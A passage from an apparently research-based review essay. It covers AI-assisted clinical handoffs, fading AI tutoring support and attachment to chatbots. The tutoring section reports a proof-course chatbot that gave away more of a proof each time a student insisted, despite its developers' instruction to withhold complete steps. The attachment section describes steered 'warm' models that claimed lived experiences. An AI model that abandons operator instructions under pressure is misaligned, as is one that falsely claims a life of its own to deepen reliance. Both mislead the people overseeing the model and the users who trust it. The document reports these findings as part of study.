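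Even an accurate summary can cause problems, because it can show a human something that the person said because no human was listening. Rollwage and colleagues cite research suggesting that people report more severe symptoms to digital tools than they otherwise would. *Application of Narrative and AI-Assisted Follow-Up After Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* reports a randomised trial whose researchers suspect that shame led some young men to prefer describing symptoms to an AI, though this was only their interpretation.

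The therapist may badly need to know something the client told the AI, but the client may feel betrayed if the AI passes it on, and never come back. Outside an emergency, the AI could offer to include the subject, leave it out, or note only that the client would like to raise something in person. With the last option, the therapist knows to make room for the subject, and the client still decides when to talk about it.

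### Getting a named person to accept

The University of Pennsylvania's health system texted patients for 30 days after discharge, asking "Is there anything we can help you with today?" *Patient Interaction Phenotypes With an Automated SMS Text Message–Based Program* explains that when someone replied yes and chose a type of problem, the request went to an inbox in the patient's electronic record, and the practice was supposed to phone within one business day. The deadline is clear, but a request sent on Friday evening could wait until Monday, and everyone who shares an inbox can assume a colleague is handling the request.

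A handoff should count as complete only when a named nurse accepts the case, not when the message is sent. If nobody accepts by a deadline, the system should alert someone else and tell the patient about the delay. The AI should keep checking on the patient until someone accepts the case.

Hospitals have a similar problem at every change of shift. Many use a format called I-PASS, which covers how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of tasks and what might go wrong, and ends with the incoming clinician repeating the main points back. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) found that medical errors fell by 23% when nine hospitals introduced I-PASS along with training. The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. An AI can fill in the first four parts, but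 if it only sends a written summary, the person taking over doesn't get to confirm the main points or ask questions.

### Making the introduction

Evidence is mixed on whether a warm handoff, in which the patient is personally introduced to the next clinician, gets more people to appointments than a phone number does. *Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments* (2018) studied patients whose doctors had referred them to mental health clinicians at an urban American hospital. Patients who were introduced were no more likely to attend their first appointment than those who weren't (odds ratio 0.96, where 1 means no difference). Doctors may have made more effort to introduce the patients they expected to miss the appointment, which would hide a benefit. The researchers recommended keeping waits as short as possible, according to Medical Xpress' *Warm handoffs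 do not improve attendance at behavioral health intake appointments* (2018).

Other studies are more favourable but no more conclusive. *Brief introductions to increase engagement with integrated psychology services in primary care* (2025) followed 171 referred patients at a clinic where a psychology team member could meet them briefly and book a later appointment. The researchers concluded that even this short meeting can improve engagement, but they didn't assign patients to it at random. In *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care*, Fountaine, Iyar and Lutes (2023) randomly assigned 560 young adults to watch a video of one of three kinds of referral. The kind of referral affected whether they expected to accept treatment, but people who expect to accept treatment may still not go to an appointment.

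Practical help connecting with the next service may matter more than the greeting. *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs*, a systematic review, compares direct referrals with indirect ones, which leave more of the work to the patient. In one study, the share of patients who connected with a service rose from 5% to 75% after a switch to direct referral. In another, 25% of children attended a development programme after a direct referral, compared with 11% after an indirect one. These were social and educational services, so the figures may not carry over to therapy. However, results from Limbic Access also suggest that practical help matters. People who gave clinical details could book an assessment immediately, and they waited five days less than people who didn't give them.

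An AI could combine the two approaches by keeping the dizzy man on the line until a nurse joins, reading out the summary so he can correct it, and then leaving the call. In all the studies of warm handoffs, a person made the introduction, so it's unclear whether one from an AI would work as well. If no nurse is free, booking a time is better than leaving him on hold.

### Checking that contact took place

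To check that a handoff worked, a service should look for a record that the patient and the human spoke, and ask the patient whether the problem has been dealt with. A sent referral or a booked appointment doesn't show that they spoke or that the problem was resolved.

Services also have to plan for people who don't pick up. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that phoned 11,000 patients with normal mammogram results, connected with 46% of them and completed the conversation with 25%. At UHS, about 40% answer the AI's call and 30% complete it. Human callers have this problem too. Nurses in a large Canadian trial completed calls with only 45% of the patients on their list. After an unanswered call, the service should therefore try again and keep the case open. The patients who are hardest to reach may need help most, since people who didn't respond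 to the automated calls described earlier had a higher readmission rate.

### What trials of follow-up after hospital found

The Canadian trial tested calls by nurses at Fraser Health, a health authority in British Columbia. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* (MacPherson, 2026) compared 3,911 patients on the nurses' list with 3,180 who got usual care. The nurses called about 48 hours after discharge and asked about symptoms, medicines, appointments and help at home. In the following week, 9.3% of the patients on the list went to an emergency department, compared with 11.9% of the others. Over 30 days, the patients on the list made 12% fewer emergency visits after statistical adjustment. Readmissions barely differed, at 6.6% and 6.7%.

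It isn't clear that the conversations produced the benefit. To account for all of it, they would have had to lower emergency use in the first week by about 5.6 percentage points, or nearly half, among the 45% of patients who completed a call (2.5 ÷ 0.45). Yet those patients did no better than the ones the nurses couldn't reach. MacPherson suggests that the programme may have improved follow-up across the system, but the comparison patients came from the same hospitals and should have benefited too. Nurses also left voicemails with a number to ring, which may have helped. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because the number of patients on each day's list depended on how many nurses were available.

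The Pennsylvania texting programme, which tapered its messages over 30 days, did not improve outcomes. mHealthIntelligence's *Text-based virtual care program did not improve post-discharge outcomes* reports that among 4,736 patients, 23.9% of those who got the texts returned to hospital or an emergency department within 30 days, compared with 23.4% of those who didn't. Similar proportions booked a follow-up visit. Nurses were also due to call patients in both groups, so the trial tested what texting adds to a call. The texts uncovered needs in a substantial number of patients, and for some of them an emergency visit may have been the right response.

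I.M. Matters' *Postdischarge care* (2025) describes a review of 13 studies, ten of which tested a single phone call. The review found no significant effect on emergency visits or readmissions. Joel Boggan, who led it, thinks one call adds little to everything else hospitals now do at discharge, but that calls may still help with medicines, attendance at appointments and access to services.

Readmission is therefore a poor test of a handoff. In the Fraser Health trial, 40% of completed calls revealed at least one gap in the patient's understanding or follow-up care. Whether someone then resolved those gaps is a better test, because it is much closer to the purpose of a handoff.

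Independent evidence on AI callers is scarce. Ufonia employees co-wrote both the Dutch evaluation and the study of frustration. A British trial of an earlier version of Dora had public funding, according to Oxford University Hospitals. JoVE reports that Dora identified 94% of the patients in that trial whom specialists thought needed further care. But an ophthalmologist supervised every call, so the trial didn't test a handoff under ordinary conditions. A UHS executive told Becker's that patients who complete the AI's call have about a 5% lower readmission rate than those who don't, but healthier patients may be more likely to complete it. The review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* cites large reductions in rehospitalisation, but from tools that predict risk or alert staff. No independent trial appears to have compared patients whom an AI passes to nurses with patients whom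 nurses call directly.

### Offering help to people who don't want to be a burden

All of this assumes the person wants to talk to a human. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recent mental health problems. About half had thought about suicide or wished they were dead in the past year. Most could already reach a professional, since 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Yet 62.4% said they had turned to AI because they didn't want to burden or worry another person, about twice as many as said they couldn't afford professional help. The survey listed more personal reasons than practical ones, which may have widened the difference.

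Another 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's, if they went into hospital. Connecting someone to a clinician instantly doesn't reduce that fear and may make it worse.

The researchers also asked participants to rank six ways for an AI to respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Of the participants, 21.8% ranked connecting the person to a human immediately first, and 24.8% ranked it last. On average, participants with no recent suicidal thoughts clearly preferred crisis resources or a human to further conversation with the AI, while those with two or more signs of high risk had almost no preference either way. Participants were responding to an imagined conversation, so their rankings can't show which response keeps people safest. The rankings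 suggest, however, that automatically transferring everyone will put off many of the people the transfer is meant to help.

Repeating the advice to seek professional help may not help much either. Nearly all participants approved of chatbots suggesting professional or crisis support, but those who received this suggestion more often were no more likely to contact a professional. Participants who received suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.0), but this could be because people with supportive friends talk about them to the chatbot. Varadarajan and colleagues recommend asking what makes human contact difficult, explaining what a connection would involve, and helping the person choose a step that feels possible. For example, the chatbot might help draft a short message to a friend, or prepare a summary for a therapist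 that the person can correct or delete.

When someone's life is in immediate danger, the service may have to act against their wishes. In other cases, the wording of the offer could affect whether they accept. A text asking whether a patient needs anything makes them request help, and someone who hates to be a burden can easily reply no. If the dizzy man says he doesn't want to bother a nurse on a Sunday, the caller could tell him that a nurse has time set aside for these calls this afternoon and ask whether two o'clock or four would suit him better. He could still refuse, but he wouldn't have to ask for a favour.

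## Fading support so that people can manage without the AI

Some people have nobody to take over when an interim AI's role ends. Fading the help as they improve is meant to prepare them to manage alone. This works only if they keep what they gained from the help, and several experiments with learners suggest that people often don't.

### Better practice, worse exams

In the best-known of these experiments, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues followed about 1,000 high school students practising mathematics. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have missed the harm. A version with tutoring guardrails did less harm.

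A few minutes of AI help may be enough to make people perform worse without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with American adults recruited online. One group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The other group practised without AI. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups faced the same three problems alone. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as a sign of giving up.

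| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants could meet that threshold by copying from the AI. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

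How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had practised without AI. The groups had started with similar scores, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

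Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. People who never struggle also don't find out what they can do. A simpler explanation is that the AI group had less practice. Some may also have resented losing the AI without notice. In the last two experiments, the researchers also took a sidebar away from the comparison group, but it held only general test tips or worked solutions they had already seen, which people would miss less than the AI.

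Everyone took the final test immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day. Participants also lost the AI all at once, so the experiments show what can happen when answers on demand suddenly stop, a situation that fading should prevent.

### Evidence from ordinary courses

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, found a milder version of the problem in a university course on mathematical proof. They randomly assigned 153 students to get AI support after either the first midterm or the second. While only the first group had AI support, that group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the next exam, which students took without AI, the first group averaged 69.95 and the second 71.52.

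After adjustment for earlier exam scores, the estimated effect of early access was −2.47 points (95% confidence interval −5.60 to +0.66). The AI may therefore have done no harm, but the students almost certainly didn't carry all of their homework gain into the exam.

One form of support was a chatbot that students could ask about anything, and the other commented on a proof only after the student had attempted it. Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score 3.02 points lower. Requests for comments on an attempted proof had no such association. Less confident students sent more messages, so heavy use may partly be a sign of struggling, although the researchers adjusted for confidence and the previous exam. Requiring students to make an attempt before they get help is still an easy precaution.

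Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In a separate placement test, answering times diverged in the same way only when nobody was supervising.

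The placement test also included randomly assigned questions on material that students should have retained. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. That would lower a 70% chance of answering correctly to about 64%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% to a 44% fall. The records also don't show which students used AI, and most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. Still, a general decline in mathematics would not easily explain the pattern, because it should have affected graph problems too.

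### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger, who co-wrote the proof study, and Vincent Aleven call the underlying problem the assistance dilemma. A tutor that gives too little help leaves the learner stuck, but one that gives too much does the thinking the learner needs to practise. Learners need less help as they improve, so a tutor that always gives the same amount will eventually give too much.

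General-purpose assistants may do this unless someone instructs them otherwise. For *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), Lee, Baek and colleagues examined 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini gave to 203 students on a university course in 2024 and 2025. Its only standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers sorted the replies by how much of the work they left to the student:

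| Kind of reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave a complete solution | 55.2% |
| Explained an approach that the student still had to apply | 40.3% |
| Hinted at a relevant idea or the place of an error | 0.3% |
| Asked the student to reason or try | 2.0% |
| Gave no real help with the task | 2.2% |

An AI model did the sorting, and its labels matched those of human raters about three quarters of the time. It mislabeled solutions as explanations much more often than the reverse, so the true share of complete solutions may be higher.

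The researchers rated each reply separately and did not track whether students got less help as they improved. But more than 95% of replies fell in the top two categories, so support could have faded only a little. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, and newer models may be better at judging when to hold back. Someone would still need to tell them that the goal is the student's independence, and a student who wants to finish an assignment is unlikely to do so.

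The amount of help in the replies added almost nothing to predictions of students' exam scores once the researchers accounted for earlier results and the kinds of questions students asked. This is weak evidence that the amount doesn't matter, because nearly all the students got a lot of help.

Telling a model to hold back may not be enough. The developers of the proof course's chatbot had told it to ask guiding questions and avoid giving complete proof steps. One student answered its questions with "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer", and got more of the proof each time. The chatbot gave more help when the student insisted, whether or not the student had tried.

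Another student had made a real attempt at counting card hands, but the chatbot said the method counted some hands twice when it left some out. A guiding question about the wrong mistake is no better than a wrong answer, and the student may take longer to notice the error.

### How CoMeT adjusts its help

In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the contingency rule from human tutoring in CoMeT, an AI tutor for people learning to program. Under this rule, the tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success. The learner has a chat window, a space for a written plan and a code editor, which stays locked until the planning phase is over. The tutor runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, but fixed tests decide whether a program is correct.

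The designers first divide each task into decision points, which are choices that the program depends on and that the instructions leave the learner to work out. One task is a bus fare calculator. An adult without a discount card pays $1.40, plus $0.30 for peak travel (before 9am or from 5pm onwards). The learner has to decide whether exactly 9:00 counts as peak, which determines whether the fare is $1.70 or $1.40.

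CoMeT tracks the set of decisions the learner has not yet settled, U, and the current level of help, r, which starts at 1. After each turn, it removes from U any decisions the learner has just settled.

It then checks whether the learner has taken up the last piece of help, which it records as τ = 1 for yes and τ = 0 for no. The level changes as follows:

- If τ = 1, r returns to 1.
- If CoMeT offered help and τ = 0, r rises by 1.
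- Otherwise r stays the same, for example when the learner asks a simple question that CoMeT can just answer.

There are three levels of asking, after which CoMeT concedes, meaning that it makes the decision itself. For the 9:00 decision they might look like this:

| Level | Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | Name the decision and point to where the answer lies | Ask whether 9:00 is peak, and point to the words "before 9am" |
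| r = 2 | Repeat the question with a narrower hint | Ask whether 9:00 is itself before 9:00 |
| r = 3 | Work through a smaller problem of the same kind | Explain that if delivery is free above $50, a $50 order still pays for delivery, then ask what this means for 9:00 |
| r = 4 | Concede | Say that 9:00 will count as off-peak because "before 9am" excludes it, and write the code that way |

Suppose a learner asks CoMeT to write the program. CoMeT asks about 9:00 at level 1, and the learner repeats the request. This doesn't count as take-up, so r rises to 2. The learner then says they don't know, and r rises to 3. After the delivery example, the learner writes that 9:00 must be off-peak. CoMeT removes the 9:00 decision from U and returns r to 1, so its next question, perhaps about which fare a passenger aged exactly 60 pays, again comes with the lightest help.

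If the delivery example had failed too, r would have reached 4, and CoMeT would have supplied the 9:00 decision and left the learner to make the others. Requests for hints and for finished code count towards the same total, so a learner can't restart the sequence by asking in a different way.

CoMeT needs both records because people can make progress without finishing. A learner might respond to the first hint by adding a line about 9:00 to the plan but leave the fare blank. CoMeT could treat this as take-up and return to the lightest help, but keep the 9:00 decision in U for later.

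The hardest part is deciding whether τ is 1 or 0. CoMeT first searches the learner's messages and work for patterns that the designers wrote for each decision. If the patterns don't give a clear answer, the language model judges in one word whether the learner has resolved the difficulty. If that judgement is unclear, CoMeT counts any sufficiently long message as take-up. This favours learners who are working in ways the patterns don't cover, but it can also count a long answer to the wrong question as take-up.

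Hou and colleagues describe a model that gives way after three requests, but some of the instructions they print set the number at two. Anyone who copies the design will need to choose between the two numbers.

### What happened when people used it

The researchers compared CoMeT with two other tutors that used the same model. One answered questions and wrote code whenever asked. The other only asked questions, unless a learner gave up or had been stuck for a set number of rounds. The 131 adults in the analysis each did three Python tasks, one with each tutor.

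| | CoMeT | Answers on request | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| Sessions where the learner asked the tutor to build something | 50% | 51% | 24% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 25.3 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| Complete programs the tutor wrote in chat, per session | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Sessions where the tutor surrendered the full answer | 6% | 60% | 16% |

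People reported more effort with CoMeT than with the tutor that answered on request, even though CoMeT wrote more code for them. Hou and colleagues conclude that how much work a tutor does matters less than what the learner must decide first. An interim tutor could therefore write the code for a learner who has already worked out what the program should do.

CoMeT surrendered the full answer in about one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor. But the table shows that CoMeT wrote as many complete programs in chat as the tutor that answered on request. For CoMeT and the question-only tutor, the researchers counted a surrender only when the safety rule for stuck learners took effect. The lower rate is good evidence that fewer people gave up with CoMeT than with the question-only tutor, but it doesn't show how many did the programming themselves.

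### When it was safe to reduce help

CoMeT returned to the lightest help 551 times, and the researchers examined 515 of these cases. The learner had answered CoMeT's question in only 282 of them. In others, the learner had pasted in a revised plan or program, said that everything was fine, or written about something else. The researchers treated a reduction in help as a mistake if CoMeT later had to concede a decision that was still open when it reduced the help.

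By this measure, thorough answers were no safer than short ones. CoMeT later conceded 30% of the open decisions after a full explanation, 26% after a pasted plan or program, and 20% after a bare statement that things were fine. After a message about a different decision, it conceded 65%. That last figure comes from only 20 decisions, but in a broader comparison the rate was also higher when the learner's message didn't address the decision (40%) than when it did (29%).

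Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor can reduce its help when the learner's reply is about the right decision, even if the reply contains little. This counts against their fallback rule, which treats a long message as a success. A future version of the rule could instead check what the message is about.

The measure of safety is narrow, though, because CoMeT concedes only after the learner has failed to take up several rounds of help. Someone who says "it's fine" and moves on may never reach that point, whether or not they understood. The low concession rate after such replies could therefore reflect learners who stopped asking.

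More importantly, nobody tested these learners later without AI. Everyone in the analysis had finished all three tasks in a single sitting, with a tutor present throughout. The study shows that CoMeT can reduce help within a task and keep people working, but not that they would write a better program the following week. To prepare a class to work without the tutor, a school would also need the tutor to help less from one lesson to the next, until pupils noticed problems like the 9:00 boundary before the tutor mentioned them.

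### What remains when the guidance stops

*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when an AI's support ends. The researchers randomly assigned students in a robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university, to one of two AI tutors for three lab sessions over six weeks. One tutor responded to requests with questions that made students reason, while the other made them improve a vague request before it would answer. Students then did a three-week project in which they could use the same AI without either form of guidance.

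The two tutors produced similar learning in the first two sessions. Among the 66 students who took part in the third, those using the questioning tutor learned more, by 0.72 standard deviations. But they had started that session 0.52 behind, so they finished only about 0.2 ahead, and some of their gain may be low starting scores returning to normal.

During the project, students who had used the questioning tutor were more likely to ask the AI for help understanding the work, and students who did so tended to understand the project better. Only 52 students chose to use the AI then, so they may not represent the course. The result is still encouraging for interim AI, because a pupil who loses a school's tutor will probably still have ChatGPT. A habit of asking for explanations could protect some of what the pupil learned, even if the pupil never works entirely without AI.

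The study had no group without a tutor, so it can't show how much either tutor added. Brender and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an interface improved students' requests only while they had it. Changing how people use a tool is therefore much easier than giving them a lasting habit.

### The costs of holding back

Withholding help can drive people away before they learn anything. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an AI teaching assistant's guardrails when given the option. In another study, pupils given an AI that only asked questions did the minimum at first, then refused to use it. Other students used unrestricted tools against their course's rules.

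CoMeT reduced this problem but did not remove it. Learners rated it less frustrating than the question-only tutor after each task, but when they had to name the most frustrating of the three tutors at the end, 40 chose CoMeT and 40 chose the question-only tutor. The system detected distress in 8% of CoMeT sessions and 16% of question-only sessions, compared with under 1% when the tutor just gave the answer. The participants were also paid volunteers, and a pupil with homework due the next morning has less reason than they did to put up with repeated questions.

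Another drawback is a slow start. In the first session at EPFL, students with the questioning tutor did substantially worse on the practical tasks than those with the other tutor, but the difference disappeared by the second session. A school that tried such a tutor for a week might reject it before pupils had learned how to use it. If an interim tutor will be in place for only a few weeks, pupils will spend a large part of that time getting used to it.

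If a tutor gives in too readily, people learn how to make it give in. A learner who wants the answer can claim to be giving up, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from real despair in their records. It is probably better to let a learner who is pretending miss some practice than to leave a distressed one stuck.

### Taking a robot out of the home

Studies of tutoring measure skills such as programming, but a trial with autistic children measured anxiety and interest in other people, which are closer to the concerns of emotional support. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 families in China with an autistic child aged five to nine who had used Qrobot for up to three months. Qrobot is a small desktop penguin robot that talks, plays stories and runs quizzes, including some about emotions. The researchers randomly assigned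 half the families to keep using it and half to put it out of sight and reach for eight weeks.

Parents or guardians completed questionnaires about each child's empathy, anxiety and interest in social contact at the start, after four weeks and after eight. The children reported their own anxiety and took a test of how well they could read emotions from pictures of eyes. The final analysis covered 19 children who kept the robot and 18 who lost it.

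| Average score | Kept the robot: start | Kept the robot: week 8 | Robot removed: start | Robot removed: week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in social contact | 35.1 | 30.2 | 32.8 | 41.2 |
| Reading emotions | 13.8 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 16.6 |
| Empathy | 37.4 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 40.6 |
| Anxiety, reported by guardian | 37.8 | 32.6 | 40.4 | 40.2 |

After the robot left, children became more interested in people and better at reading emotions. One mother said her son began bringing her picture books and asking her to read. Children who kept the robot became less anxious, and some guardians described shorter tantrums. But one child who could answer the robot's questions about emotions seemed confused when his sister cried.

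The children who lost the robot did not become more anxious. One guardian said that their child asked for it a few times and adapted after about a week. But these children missed the further relief that the other group got, which is a real loss for an anxious child. The trial doesn't show how to weigh that loss against more interest in other people.

*Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same trial. The two papers share a design, several identical averages and many of the same comments from parents, so they count as one piece of evidence. Some details differ. *Beyond Usability* reports 44 children at the start and 40 at the end, and an average score for social interest after removal of 37.2, where the other paper has 41.2. The advantage over children who kept the robot is therefore either seven or eleven points. Both papers show an advantage, but the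 unexplained difference is a reason not to rely on its exact size.

Guardians knew whether the robot had gone, and their expectations may have affected their answers. The emotion test, which is less open to this problem, also favoured removal. After the robot was removed, 11 of the 18 guardians reported doing more activities with their child, such as reading or playing outside, and nine reported more time with tablets or television. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the parents. The trial illustrates a handoff to other people well, but it is a poor test of whether a child can manage with less support.

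The trial also removed the robot all at once, so it didn't test fading. It had no comparison group of children who never used a robot, so it can't show whether losing the robot left children better or worse off than never having had one.

### From algebra to emotional support

In the tutoring studies, how well people did with the AI was a poor guide to how well they did without it, and the same is probably true of emotional support. Therabot's users kept their improvement after its daily prompts stopped, but they could still open the app. If a chatbot calms someone every night, their mood at the end of the conversation doesn't show whether they are learning to calm themselves or relying on the chatbot to do it.

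Requiring an attempt before giving help could also work for coping skills. Someone who wakes up worrying might know an exercise for postponing the worry until morning. The AI could first ask what they have tried, then remind them of the exercise, then go through it with them. If they managed it alone on Tuesday, the AI would start with the least help again on Wednesday. The same approach might have helped Pan, the researcher who kept asking ChatGPT about his blood pressure. ChatGPT could have asked him what his doctor's advice implied about the latest reading before reassuring him. None of these studies tested this kind of fading.

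CoMeT's rule for success is much harder to transfer to mental health support. A program either charges the right fare or doesn't, and the fare rules stay the same overnight. Anxiety can return for reasons unrelated to how well someone has practised, so a bad night after a good week is weak evidence that the AI reduced its help too soon. Replies are also harder to interpret. If a learner tells CoMeT that everything is fine, the worst result is usually a faulty program, but a depressed person who says the same may be hiding how they feel, especially if they hate being a burden.

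Making someone struggle before helping them is also much more dangerous when they are in distress. A pupil can spend ten minutes stuck on a boundary case without harm, but someone who mentions suicide should not have to attempt a coping exercise before the AI offers to connect them to a person. A patient with chest pain should not have to recall which symptoms are urgent before the AI tells them. An interim AI could reasonably fade its help with a technique the person is learning, while always giving safety information in full.

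People don't outgrow the need for company as they outgrow hints. A user may have learned to manage panic and still want someone to talk to at night. The AI can help that person practise inviting a friend round, but it can't judge success by how little company they want. In the robot trial, most of the guardians were doing more with their children after the robot had gone. An adult who lives alone may have nobody to step in like that, so less contact with the AI could leave them with less company overall.

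## How an AI's manner affects attachment and leaving

Some people may become attached to an AI and find it hard to leave even when they no longer need its help. The attachment could come from the person, the amount of use or the way the AI behaves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the effects of AI companions seem to depend on all three. A service that offers a chatbot to people on its waiting list can choose how the chatbot talks to them, though not who joins the list.

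### How common strong attachment is

Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. According to Platformer, more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week when OpenAI published the estimate in October 2025, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI does not appear to have released a newer figure. Research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also found that emotional use of ChatGPT was rare and that, even among heavy users, a small group accounted for much of it.

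Surveys find that many people use AI for emotional support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe distress. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) finds that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

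These figures are compatible with OpenAI's, because people can seek support from an AI without becoming strongly attached to it. But strong attachment will probably be more common than 0.15% among people offered a waiting-list chatbot, because they have all asked for psychological help, while ChatGPT's users include people who just want a recipe or a spreadsheet formula.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found no clear evidence of true attachment or addiction. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to the other party, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and feels distress when separated. Someone who opens an app whenever they panic meets only the second condition.

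How attached someone becomes to a chatbot depends partly on the person. Dolan cites a study in which people who worry more about rejection in human relationships reported more problematic chatbot use. Two patients could therefore use the same chatbot for the same eight weeks, and one could find it much harder to leave.

### Controlling how warm an AI is

The best evidence on design comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In this study, people were randomly assigned to AI models that were relationship-seeking to different degrees. A strongly relationship-seeking model, which I'll call warm, joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have lived experiences, disclosed more about itself over time and acted invested in the user. A cold model was formal and avoided all this.

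The researchers could have instructed a model in words to be warm, but participants might then have talked it out of the role. They used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, which pass through a series of layers. The researchers took pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one cold. They then trained another list of numbers, v, to add to the activations, h, at one layer. Adding v made the warm reply more likely, and subtracting it made the cold reply more likely. A multiplier, λ, sets the dose:

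h′ = h + λv

The researchers varied λ from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest) in steps of 0.5. At λ = 0, the model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaved as it normally would. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with λ and the replies stayed coherent.

The main research involved 3,534 British adults in two trials. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the same version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or government policy, and to use an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations.

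### Four weeks of conversations

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones over the four weeks. All the measures ran from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over) | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance (wanting to consult the AI between sessions, or acting on what it said) | +2.7 |
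| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |

Warmth therefore made people somewhat sadder to leave the AI, though they found it no more helpful. It affected reliance much less than the subject of conversation did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened over the month. A therapy chatbot can't avoid personal matters, so even a very restrained one is likely to produce some reliance.

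Attachment and engagement both peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at the warmest setting, perhaps because an AI that claimed to have a life of its own put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.28, more than halfway from Llama's normal manner to the peak. Companies may have changed their models' manner since, but a service that deploys a general-purpose model unadjusted shouldn't assume that the model's manner is neutral.

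The appeal of warmth also faded. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was four points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. If a clinic asked patients to try several chatbots for ten minutes and pick one, they would probably pick a warmer chatbot than they would want after a month.

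Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week. Participants answered the question every Friday, and until the fourth week they knew they would talk to the AI again on Monday. A survey halfway through a deployment is therefore likely to understate how people will feel when it ends. Distress rose with the cold versions too, so a restrained manner can't remove all the sadness of an ending.

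Warm AI did not improve people's emotional or social health compared with cold AI. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05). The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to +0.10). These results rule out all but very small benefits for this group. But the participants were members of the public, most of whom had less room to improve than somebody waiting for therapy, and the AI had not been trained to give therapy.

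### Person, use and design together

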